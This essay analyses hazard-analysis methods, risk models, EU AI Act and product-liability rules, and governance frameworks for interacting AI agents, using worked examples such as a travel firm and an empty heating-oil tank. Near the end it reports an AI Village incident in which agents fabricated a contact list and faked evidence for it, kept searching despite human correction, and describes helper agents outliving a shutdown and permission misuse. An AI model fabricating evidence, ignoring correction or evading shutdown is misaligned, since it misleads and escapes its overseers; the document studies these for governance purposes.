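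The engineers had worked hard on how the program calculated reductions, but much less on whether its information was right. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this pattern is common at Google. The travel firm has the same weakness, because its agents decide on credits without knowing what the customer has already received. The outage illustrates how STPA directs attention to missing feedback, but Google published the analysis after the outage, so it does not test whether STPA can predict failures.

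All these accounts come from people who promote STPA within the company. They report many flaws that STPA found, but not how many outages later occurred in systems that engineers had already analysed with it. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell how much STPA misses.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who build AI products for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), asking how they managed social and ethical risks and what they first thought of STPA and FMEA. Their existing processes were inconsistent, and the interviews suggested that either method could give them a useful structure, but that both would be hard to fit into the pace of AI development. These first reactions can help predict whether a team will adopt a method, but they don't show whether it would find the right hazards.

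### Two analysts, two diagrams

The results of an STPA depend heavily on how the analyst draws the control structure. Suppose one analyst of the travel firm draws a single box marked "service agents", with one arrow to the customer's account. This diagram doesn't show that the agents are unaware of one another's payments. A second analyst draws three boxes and notices that no arrow carries the running total back to any of them. A third includes the agents that customers use to make claims, and finds hazards that the other two missed.

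In a two-day workshop described in Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, seven engineers each drew a control structure for their own system, and many struggled to find the right level of detail. Holthaus concludes that this takes time, practice and help from an expert. A typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, although one with only four exposed missing feedback. Most people who attended a later three-day workshop did not analyse their own systems afterwards.

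These experiences show that STPA demands skill. They do not show how much two analysts would disagree about the same system, because each engineer at the first workshop worked on a different one. Analysts can also disagree when they use the older methods, since two engineers can write different FMEA tables for the same system.

Defenders of STPA can reply that it at least makes the analyst's judgements visible. Anyone can ask why three agents share a box in the diagram, or why a command is missing from the table of unsafe actions. In the podcast, Klein calls the method "a question-prompting engine". A supervisor or customer who knows the work can often answer questions that the analyst could not.

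An analysis can make its judgements visible and still be incomplete. A reviewer can challenge what is in the diagram, but will notice an omission only by thinking of the missing item independently. If no reviewer knows that customers have started to use their own agents, nobody will point out that the diagram omits those agents. The four types of unsafe control action may cover every way a given command can be unsafe, but somebody still has to think of the command and of the circumstances that make it dangerous.

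Klein and colleagues nevertheless describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list" of the ways a system can have a loss. Google's practice cannot confirm this, because its engineers usually stop after about a fifth of an analysis, having already found plenty to fix. Leveson seems more cautious. She asked in a talk whether anyone can assure safety, and the notes on that talk in Surfing Complexity's blog post *Safe by design?* (2020) have the heading "All we can do is find problems".

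A firm can get a rough idea of what its analysts have missed by employing two teams that do not communicate. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50.

The teams have found 35 different hazards between them, so about 15 remain. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training will tend to find and overlook the same hazards. This would make the overlap large and the estimate too low, so the firm should treat the estimate as a minimum. A small overlap would still be a clear sign that neither list is close to complete.

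### The case against probabilities

Once the firm has a list of hazards, it would like to know which matter most. Leveson has long argued that likelihood is a poor guide when the causes lie in software or in an organisation. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick by observing thousands of similar valves, but software does not wear out as valves do. A flaw in its requirements is there from the first day and takes effect whenever the right circumstances arise. Engineers can fix a flaw once they know about it, but they have no way to estimate the likelihood of harm from one they haven't found.

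Managers' decisions are no easier to quantify. No table shows how often a bonus for closing cases quickly leads staff to skip a check. Leveson worries that analysts will either leave such causes out or invent a figure for them, and that the total will look precise either way. On this view, it is better to assume that the dangerous situation will occur and design the system to keep it from leading to a loss.

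Leveson and Turner investigated accidents in the 1980s in which the Therac-25, a radiation machine, killed and injured patients. They found that the manufacturer's fault tree put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The manufacturer did not justify the number, and its analysis left out software errors, which later contributed to massive overdoses.

Kroll and colleagues similarly object that organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of several components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. They add that these probabilities tend to assume proper maintenance, which organisations often neglect.

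The argument needs some adjustment for AI agents. Traditional software does the same thing each time it receives the same input, but an agent built on a language model may not, so a tester can run it hundreds of times and count how often it fails. Ma and colleagues counted how often their simulated agents exceeded a shared cap, which gave them a failure frequency for a flaw in a workflow's design. That frequency applies only to the simulated conditions. The travel firm would still need to know how often real customers contact several desks, and how that will change once customers have their own agents.

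### Why firms want numbers anyway

Designing for the worst case also has a drawback. In the podcast, Snover says the form of STPA taught at MIT suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to deal with every hazard, but doesn't work for commercial software. Google's engineers also avoid probabilities, because estimating them accurately requires a great many observations. They rank scenarios by the number of ways each can occur and the cost of preventing it, and look for cheap measures that remove most of the problem. Klein and colleagues plot possible fixes on a chart of effort against impact.

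This ranking still depends partly on likelihood. A hazard that can arise in ten rare ways may matter less than one that can arise in one common way. An engineer who places a fix at the "high impact" end of the chart has probably made some judgement of how often the hazard would occur, even without writing it down.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) argues that without numbers it is hard to compare risks in different fields, judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, or enforce a limit on acceptable risk. The report draws on a workshop with 22 experts and deals mainly with catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control. Building a risk model is also useful in itself, because the team has to state its assumptions and can see where evidence is missing.

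By a rough estimate, triple payments cost the travel firm between $90 and $9,000 a month, depending on how often its agents pay in the same case. Suppose a shared record of credits would cost $500 a month to run. The estimate is too wide to show whether the record would save money, so the firm needs to find out how often its agents pay in the same case. Checking 200 past cases for multiple credits would probably be enough, and would cost much less than making the wrong decision for a year.

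Several of the report's contributors build quantitative risk models themselves, yet they acknowledge many problems with them. One is that a model can include only some of the possible scenarios, so its total is often a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound may be enough for choosing between two safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs to know how bad things could be.

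Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most modellers assume that the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. If the evidence is poor, a detailed model may only give a false impression of accuracy, and small changes in its assumptions can produce very different results.

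Harm from interaction can also be hard to model with Bayesian networks, which one of the main proposals uses. These are diagrams in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, but the electricity market described earlier has one, because buying raises the price and the higher price leads other agents to buy. A modeller would have to extend the network or simulate the agents instead, and either approach requires more assumptions.

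Good estimates also require experts who understand both AI and the field at risk, and few people do. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to play the part of experts. The workshop's participants were interested but wary, because an AI system would be helping to estimate the danger of systems like itself.

The most serious problem is that nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they describe, because the catastrophes have not happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps by experiment and building several models with different assumptions. If the models give very different totals but rank the safeguards in the same order, a firm can rely on the ranking more than on any of the totals. The agreement means less if the models share a mistaken assumption, such as that harm always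 begins with a fault.

### A model with three factors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a much simpler model, in which the expected loss from each decision is

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The middle factor is the most original part of the model. Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on making AI more accurate and too little on catching its errors before they take effect.

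Suppose the travel firm's complaints agent handles 1,000 claims a month and wrongly approves 2% of them because it misreads the flight record. The firm catches one mistake in ten before the money goes out, and the average wrongful credit is $80. The expected loss for each claim is

0.02 × 0.9 × $80 = $1.44,

or $1,440 a month. The firm could pay $300 a month for a better check of flight records, which would halve the errors. Or it could pay staff $1,500 a month to approve every credit, so that only one mistake in five got through.

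| Option | P(F) | P(H \| F, A) | Expected loss per month | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 90% | $1,440 | $0 | $1,440 |
| Better record check | 1% | 90% | $720 | $300 | $1,020 |
| Staff approval | 2% | 20% | $320 | $1,500 | $1,820 |

The record check is the best choice here. If the average wrongful credit were $800, the totals would be $14,400, $7,500 and $4,700, and staff approval would be the best choice instead. The calculation is easy to follow, and a manager who doubts a figure can change it and see whether the decision changes.

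The $90 overspend does not appear anywhere in the table. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a failure, but each of the three $80 credits was correct. Before they make this assumption, the probability of harm has two parts:

P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F).

The second part covers harm that occurs without a faulty agent, and the assumption sets it to zero. If the three agents' decisions coincide completely, the overspend costs the firm $9,000 a month, over six times as much as the wrongful credits. A firm that relied on the model would improve its record check but do nothing about the overspend.

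An analyst could still apply the model by treating the whole workflow as the system and counting a failure whenever credits on a case exceed $150. But the model also assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, which is doubtful for a group of agents. If staff have to approve each credit, payments slow down, and whoever approves the second credit on a case may notice the first. Greater oversight then changes P(F) as well as P(H | F, A), so the firm cannot treat them as separate.

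The failure probability in the model's main historical example is less reliable than it looks. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after an error in new software reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah take $500 million as the most the firm could have lost and 0.9 as the probability that a failure would lead to harm. From these figures and the actual loss, they calculate a failure probability of about 98%. But the formula gives an average loss over many days, most of which would have been uneventful, and $440 million is the loss from a single day. The probability of an accident can't be worked out from that accident alone. The result also depends on the assumed 0.9, since the same calculation with a value of 1 gives 88%.

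Srivastava and Sah leave testing to future work and set out what it would require. Researchers would need more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. They would also need to know how many similar systems had no incident, because they cannot calculate a rate from incidents alone.

### Checking predictions against incidents

A blind comparison on a working group of agents could do much to settle whether STPA or FMEA finds more hazards. An independent organiser would recruit, say, four teams for each method and give them all the same documents, access to staff and hours of work. Each team would submit a sealed list of hazards. After a year, investigators who did not know which team had written which list would match the lists to the system's incidents and near misses.

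Having four teams for each method would also let the investigators measure how much analysts differ. If the STPA teams disagreed with one another as much as with the FMEA teams, the choice of analyst would matter more than the choice of method. The investigators should record how many predicted hazards were trivial, since a team could otherwise do well by listing everything it could think of.

The organiser could not ethically keep a dangerous flaw secret for a year. A reviewer would have to open the lists early and report anything serious to the operator, who would fix it before it caused an incident. Testers could still reproduce such flaws in a copy of the system and count those that proved real. A single system might also have too few incidents for a clear answer. If the STPA teams predicted 14 of 20 incidents and the FMEA teams 10, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the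 organiser would need to repeat the study at several firms.

The dispute about probabilities is easier to settle for common losses than for rare ones. Assessors could record their estimates in advance and compare them with what happens. If the estimates are accurate, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. The travel firm could run this test within months, because it has 1,000 cases a month. If the estimates proved accurate, Leveson's objection would be much weaker for common losses. If they were no better than guesses, the firm could go back to ranking fixes by cost.

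The test would take far too long for catastrophes. Even if 1,000 similar systems ran for a year without a catastrophe, the true rate could be as high as about three per 1,000 systems a year. An operator who could not accept that risk would need a safeguard that works however likely the event is.

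## Can product law reach harm that no single product causes?

Legislators have to decide who must look for hazards and who pays when someone is hurt. The European Union does both mainly through product laws. Its AI Act sets out what companies must check before they sell or use certain AI systems. Its revised product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, gives people a claim against the maker of a defective product and now expressly covers software.

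Both laws are easiest to apply when one product is at fault, and harder when two firms' agents together cause a loss even though each behaves as specified.

### An empty tank

Suppose a housing company heats a block of flats with oil. Its purchasing agent waits while the price is falling, but always orders when the tank has three days' oil left, because delivery normally takes two days. A fuel company's sales agent cuts the price by 1% for every day that a customer waits. It also puts the cheapest orders at the back of the delivery queue, as the fuel company's terms allow.

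In January the purchasing agent waits twelve days while the price falls, then orders when three days' oil is left. Its order is now among the cheapest, so the oil takes five days to arrive. The flats have no heating for two freezing days, and a pipe bursts. Repairs to the building cost the housing company €30,000, and the water ruins €2,000 worth of a tenant's furniture.

Both agents followed their specifications. The purchasing agent would have ordered sooner if the fuel company's price had gone up and down, and the discount would have done no harm if the buyer had been a person watching the tank. Each firm bought its agent from a different software maker, so four companies had some chance to prevent the loss.

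### What companies must assess beforehand

The AI Act's most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates. The others are for use in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

Much therefore depends on a system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

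An agent that can do almost anything is hard to classify this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under these, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other material suggests that such uses are feasible. The paper also cites a 2023 study, older than the final Act, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses.

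Buying heating oil for a block of flats is not in any of the eight areas, so neither software maker has to carry out the Act's risk assessment. The main duty left for all four companies is to help their staff understand the AI systems they work with.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The first were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU approved a postponement in June, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

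#### The risk management system

Suppose a city uses a purchasing agent to manage fuel for its heating network, and the agent's purpose is to prevent dangerous shortages. The agent could then count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, one of the eight areas. Once the duties apply, the European Commission's text of *Article 9* would require its maker to have a risk management system for the agent's whole life.

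The maker first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the agent as intended. It then estimates those risks and those from foreseeable misuse, and later adds any that come to light after the sale. It has to reduce risks in much the same order as the designer of a metal-stamping press, with information and training for users last. Before selling the agent, it must test it against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and overall.

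Foreseeable misuse includes uses outside the intended purpose that result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". For example, a sales agent might persuade the purchasing agent to resell the city's oil. But the empty tank did not involve misuse, because the purchasing agent is meant to buy from suppliers. The maker would have to consider the danger of a late delivery under intended use, if that danger was reasonably foreseeable. *Recital 65*, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, supports this reading because it includes risks from the interaction between a system and its environment.

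Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The late delivery qualifies, because the maker could have its agent ask for a delivery date before deciding to wait. But the maker cannot change the fuel company's pricing and has no duty to assess it as a separate problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article therefore deals poorly with harm from real-world interactions that providers do not anticipate.

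#### Conformity assessment and the deployer

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. This process, called conformity assessment, is not government approval. Outside bodies carry it out only in limited circumstances, and the maker of the heating-network agent would normally do it alone. The maker would assess that one system against a list of requirements, and no one would have to test it together with the fuel company's agent.

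The city is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Its basic duty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, is to use the system as the provider instructs. The city must also monitor the agent, keep its logs, suspend it if it becomes dangerous and assign competent people to oversee it. Gardhouse and colleagues find these duties light, given that the deployer decides which tools and permissions an agent has. They also doubt that a deployer must set up every complex form of oversight that a provider recommends.

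The provider has to build in a way to stop the agent, but a stop button would not have kept the flats warm, because nothing looked wrong until the oil failed to arrive.

A deployer can also become a provider. If the city put the housing company's ordinary purchasing agent in charge of the heating network, the city would have to carry out the risk management and conformity assessment. The amended rules, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the original maker to help by handing over technical documents, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. The maker can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system.

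A provider must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply tools or components for its high-risk system, so that it can get the information it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. The requirement does not cover the fuel company, because its agent is the other party to a sale and not a component of anything the city runs.

The duty that comes closest to covering the empty tank applies after the sale. Providers must keep collecting evidence on how their high-risk systems perform, including, "where relevant", an analysis of interaction with other AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*. The provider might notice that its agent keeps ordering late from one supplier, but it would see only its agent's half of the exchange and might mistake the pattern for skilful bargaining. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish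 guidance on plans for this monitoring, and that guidance could specify what the analysis must contain.

### Who could be liable afterwards

The tenant with the ruined furniture can bring a claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), without relying on the AI Act. The directive makes the maker of a defective product liable even if the maker was not careless, but the tenant has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

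Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. A maker cannot defend itself just by showing that its agent followed the specification, because the specification may itself be unsafe. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

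The court must consider all the circumstances, including the reasonably foreseeable effect of "other products that can be expected to be used together with the product". The directive's example is a smart home, where a heating control might receive signals from another company's window sensor. If the sensor stops sending signals and the heating runs until something catches fire, the maker of the heating control can hardly argue that its use with a sensor was unforeseeable.

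The tenant could similarly argue that the maker of the purchasing agent should have expected it to meet sellers that reward waiting, and should have made it check the delivery date. The maker could reply that two agents on opposite sides of a sale are not "used together" in the way that a sensor and a heating control are. The wording allows both readings, and courts have not yet chosen between them. But the tenant could also argue that slow deliveries are foreseeable whoever or whatever is selling the oil.

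The claim against the sales agent's maker looks weaker, because that agent offered a real discount on published terms and had no information about the tank.

#### One defect is enough

If the court found both agents defective, the tenant could recover the full €2,000 from either maker, which could then seek a contribution from the other. If only the purchasing agent was defective, its maker would owe the full amount, even though the fuel company's slow delivery contributed to the damage. If the defect came from the language model inside the agent, the tenant could also claim from the model's maker.

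If the court found neither agent defective, the tenant would have no claim under the directive. The directive therefore covers harm from interaction only if at least one product is defective. But a court can treat an agent's failure to cope with other products as a defect.

Proving this would be hard for someone who has never seen the software. If the tenant's claim is plausible, the court can order the makers to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if they refuse. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The makers can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

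The postponement of the AI Act means its high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Before then, a claimant cannot point to a breach of them, so the presumption about safety rules is less useful.

A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. That defence will become harder to use for interactions between agents as researchers publish more examples. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

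#### Losses the directive leaves out

The housing company cannot claim its €30,000 under the directive, which limits compensation to natural persons (people, not companies). People can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, unless the property is used only for work or the data is used for work at all. They cannot claim for purely financial losses. If the tenant had only had to pay for two nights in a hotel, for example, the directive would probably not cover the bill.

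The housing company would have to rely on its contracts. It has little claim against the fuel company, which delivered within its terms, so its best claim may rest on what the maker of the purchasing agent promised. The tenant could also sue the housing company for failing to heat the flat. The directive does not affect such claims under national law.

| Company | Risk assessment required by the AI Act | Possible liability to the tenant |
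|---|---|---|
| Maker of the purchasing agent | None for an ordinary block of flats; Article 9 if the agent is high-risk | Under the directive, if the agent is defective |
| Housing company | None | Under the tenancy or for negligence |
| Maker of the sales agent | None | Under the directive, but a defect is harder to show |
| Fuel company | None | Only for negligence, which is doubtful because it kept to its terms |

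The directive works through national laws, so the tenant's rights also depend on the country. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt those laws. In a country that misses the deadline, a tenant generally cannot invoke the directive itself against a private company. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to products first sold before the new rules start. An older agent may come under the new rules later, because a substantial update counts as a new product.

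### The objection to regulating artefacts

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is a poor fit for agents because it regulates artefacts, meaning separate models and systems. The Act assumes that somebody can identify an artefact's risks, assign them to a company and reduce them by technical means. An agent's risks depend at least as much on where it works, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do as on the artefact itself.

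They illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. The system performed much better in Anthropic's offices after the company improved it and added a second agent as its chief executive. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An assessment at Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the newspaper.

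An agent may also become more dangerous without triggering new duties under the Act. If the housing company let its purchasing agent cancel long-term supply contracts, the tenants would face a greater risk of cold homes in winter. But the agent's purpose would still be to buy oil, so the Act would impose no new duties.

Gardhouse and colleagues' second objection is that responsibility is spread over "many hands". One company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it, and each knows things that the others need. The Act requires model makers to give the companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of what those models can and cannot do, but a vague list of limitations might satisfy this requirement. Many tools that agents use come from companies that are neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act deals with those companies mainly through contracts.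 When agents with different owners interact, assessing the risk requires information that no single company has.

They also argue that regulators cannot monitor agents continuously. Authorities receive much of their information before a system goes on sale, and later updates tend to come in periodic reports. Providers must report serious incidents, but only once someone can establish a causal link to their system, which is difficult if the evidence is split between two firms' records.

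Staffing adds to the problem. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with different jobs. METR, a private organisation that mainly tests whether advanced models have dangerous abilities when acting as agents, has 30 people for that task alone. The AI Office paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office more work, including supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own model. It includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office, but no figure.

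### The case for keeping the product

Some of these objections apply to the AI Act but not to liability law. The purchasing agent is outside the Act's high-risk category, but it is still a product, and its maker is liable if it is defective. That liability doesn't depend on an official having predicted that buying heating oil might be dangerous. Makers have a reason to look for such dangers themselves, because they may have to pay for the damage.

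The makers are also often in the best position to prevent the harm. Suppose 5,000 housing companies use the same purchasing agent for one building each, and 1% of the buildings run out of oil each winter. If each failure ruins €2,000 of tenants' property, the maker faces claims of up to €100,000 a year. A delivery-date check that costs €20,000 to develop would soon pay for itself. A single housing company expects to lose only €320 a year, even counting repairs to its own building, so it would not commission the check.

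Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say some risks are best handled in the underlying model, because otherwise every company that builds on it would have to add the same safeguard.

Under liability law, the tenant also does not have to work out each maker's share of the blame, because each liable maker owes the whole amount. If a maker is based outside the EU, the tenant can claim from its importer or authorised representative or, if there is neither, from a company that handles its warehousing and shipping. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. These last rules suit physical goods better than an agent that customers reach through a website, but they show how product law can provide a defendant when the maker is out of reach.

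That would be hard to replace if the law stopped treating agents as products. If the law attributed the risk only to the interaction between the two agents, each of the four companies could say that its own part had worked, and the tenant would have to prove that one of them was careless. A regulator would also find it harder to order a recall, because there would be no product to recall.

This is a good argument for keeping the product category, and Gardhouse and colleagues do not propose abolishing it. They want regulators to look beyond the product to the tools, permissions and settings that shape an agent's behaviour, and to make more use of contract, liability and financial law. As an alternative to classifying each system, California and New York have laws on advanced AI that apply according to the developer's characteristics. But Gardhouse and colleagues caution that these laws cover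 only large developers, so they could miss a capable and dangerous agent from a small one.

### Where the criticism holds

The AI Act's definition of misuse and its monitoring duty both mention other AI systems, so the claim that it treats systems as isolated artefacts is too strong. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults that arise from interaction with other systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this might require makers to prepare for failures among several agents. But the heating failed without an error or fault in either agent, so even a broad reading of that requirement might not cover that failure.

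The criticism is strongest for prevention. No company had to assess the two agents together, and none would have had to even if both were high-risk, because each maker would start from its own product and consider only what it could foresee and change. A sensible maker of purchasing agents would probably consider late deliveries, but would be much less likely to consider a pricing rule that a competitor's customer will introduce next year.

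Regulators may not need to watch agents continuously, since they oversee cars by relying on manufacturers, accident reports and investigations. The more serious problem is that the evidence of an interaction is split between companies that have no duty to combine it. A court can order both makers to disclose their records, but few tenants will sue over €2,000, and a near miss, such as a tank refilled with an hour to spare, will never reach a court. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body could pool the information that companies already report. This would help with high-risk systems, but the makers of the two heating-oil agents have nothing to report under the Act.

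Liability also gives makers too little incentive to prevent damage when most of it falls outside the directive. The empty tank caused €32,000 of damage, of which the directive covers only the tenant's €2,000, or one-sixteenth. A check on delivery dates would have prevented €1.6 million of damage across the 5,000 buildings. If the check had cost €200,000 a year, a maker that considered only the €100,000 of that damage it was liable for would not have built it. Housing companies could strengthen that incentive by demanding better contracts, but only if they knew about the risk.

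The directive provides no compensation for purely financial harm. The drivers who paid more at the German petrol stations that Assad and colleagues studied suffered no injury or property damage. Competition law is the more natural remedy, but its ban on price-fixing requires some agreement or coordination between companies, and pricing programs may be able to raise prices without one. An increase of 3.2 cents a litre would have cost a driver who bought 1,000 litres a year €32, which is too little to justify a lawsuit even if the law allowed one.

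## Governance proposals built on systems and organisational methods

When the tank ran dry in the heating-oil case, no company had a duty to examine the two agents together. Several governments and research groups have proposed giving someone that job. Their proposals differ in who would assess the agents and how much the assessor could see, and most are voluntary.

The most detailed proposal is the framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026. Under it, the organisation that deploys the agents assesses the risks. Before release, the organisation works out which other agents its own could interact with, decides whether to go ahead and chooses its controls. It then keeps checking for as long as the agents run, using activity records, tests of the whole system and reports of failures. The framework is voluntary and describes possible controls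 without prescribing any. The government has not committed to a course of action.

### Three governance tiers

Reid and colleagues sort systems by governance tier, meaning the minimum level of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent. The travel firm, for example, can change any of its three service agents, read all their records and switch them off.

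Under "federated governance", several organisations put their agents into a shared setting with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The equivalent for agents would be a contract covering matters such as testing, liability and disputes, along with shared technical systems such as a common message format and a register of identities.

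In "open environments", agents meet without a common authority. An organisation operating there can give its agent a narrow task and few tools, so that a hostile agent can't make it do much damage. Or it can give its agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this second option polycentric governance, and it requires a trustworthy way to find such agents and check their claims.

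A firm can move from one tier to another without noticing. The travel firm designed its complaints agent for human customers, but once a customer sends an AI agent to make a claim, the system includes an agent the firm does not govern. An assessor who still treats the system as singular will overestimate what the firm can control.

Reid and colleagues argue that the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share, regardless of their design, task or number. The governance tier therefore helps identify who can act, but it is a poor guide to how severe the harm could be. Singular governance covers both an assistant that books meeting rooms and the agents that the telecoms company Telstra has trialled for moving critical network services to working equipment during an outage, so the organisation still has to assess severity separately.

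### Four practices under strain

The framework focuses on four things organisations already do that become harder when agents interact. Attribution means working out which agents and people caused an outcome. Authorisation means making sure each agent acts within the authority someone has given it. Oversight means the people responsible can understand what the agents are doing and intervene. Evaluation means checking whether the system is fit for purpose before and after release.

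Authorisation can fail when one agent uses another's permissions. Suppose the bookings agent is allowed to pay cash refunds but the loyalty agent is not. The loyalty agent requests a refund for a customer, and the bookings agent pays it because it treats the request as already approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to check the original authority at every important action, even when a trusted agent passes on the request.

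Another authorisation failure occurs when staff switch off an agent but the helper agents it started keep running. The firm can prevent this by making the shutdown apply to the helpers too, and by giving every helper an expiry time in case the shutdown signal fails.

For oversight, Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue grows too long, the organisation slows the agents down or adds reviewers. It can test the arrangement by planting errors. Suppose the travel firm puts 50 wrongful credits in the supervisor's queue. If the supervisor catches 47 when given plenty of time but only 30 on an ordinary day, workload accounts for most of the ordinary day's misses. Such a test is a good answer to the objection that oversight is only nominal, because it measures what the reviewer catches.

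The table shows what an organisation can do about each practice, and where it needs help from others.

| Practice | One organisation | Several under shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Keeps one record of all its agents' actions | Signs its own records, which the shared system joins to the others | Labels its own agents, but cannot make others do the same |
| Authorisation | Checks authority at each important action | Relies on the shared rules for a waiting period before deals become final | Caps its own agents' spending and the number of copies they can make |
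| Oversight | Limits reviewers' workload and lets them stop any agent | Shares reports of incidents with the other participants | Can supervise only its own agents |
| Evaluation | Tests all its agents together | Takes part in joint tests | Tests its agents against imitation opponents and updates the tests as conditions change |

### One loss in all three tiers

Attribution is one problem that changes from tier to tier. Suppose again that a customer with a cancelled flight receives $240 when the limit is $150, and somebody has to find out why.

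If the travel firm owns all three agents, it can keep a single record of what each agent did, which messages it received and what information it had at the time. Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, or two copies of the complaints agent would look the same in the record.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons an investigation might still fail. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but too long for anyone to find the decisive step. Better record-keeping can fix both problems. But sometimes there is no decisive step, because several reasonable actions caused the harm together. Three $80 credits are an example, so the firm should decide in advance who is responsible for the total instead of looking for someone to blame afterwards.

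An incident in the AI Village, a public experiment, shows how useful a good record can be. One organisation runs the whole system, in which agents built on models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent using OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that there wasn't one. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake, but a label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have helped the agents and the people watching them to recognise it.

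Suppose that the three agents belong to an airline, a hotel-booking company and an insurer, which handle claims on a shared platform. The platform limits each customer to $150 per cancelled flight. Each company's records show one correct payment of $80, but no company can see the other two payments, so none can tell that the $240 total exceeds the limit. To reconstruct what happened, the platform needs identities that mean the same thing to every participant and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

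Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its part of the log cryptographically, so that the others can verify the signature. Signing commits the company to its account but does not prove the account true. If the insurer signs a record of an $80 payment, the airline can hold the insurer to that record but may still want to see the bank statement. The platform's contract can also settle who bears the loss. If the three companies had agreed to share any excess equally, each would owe $30.

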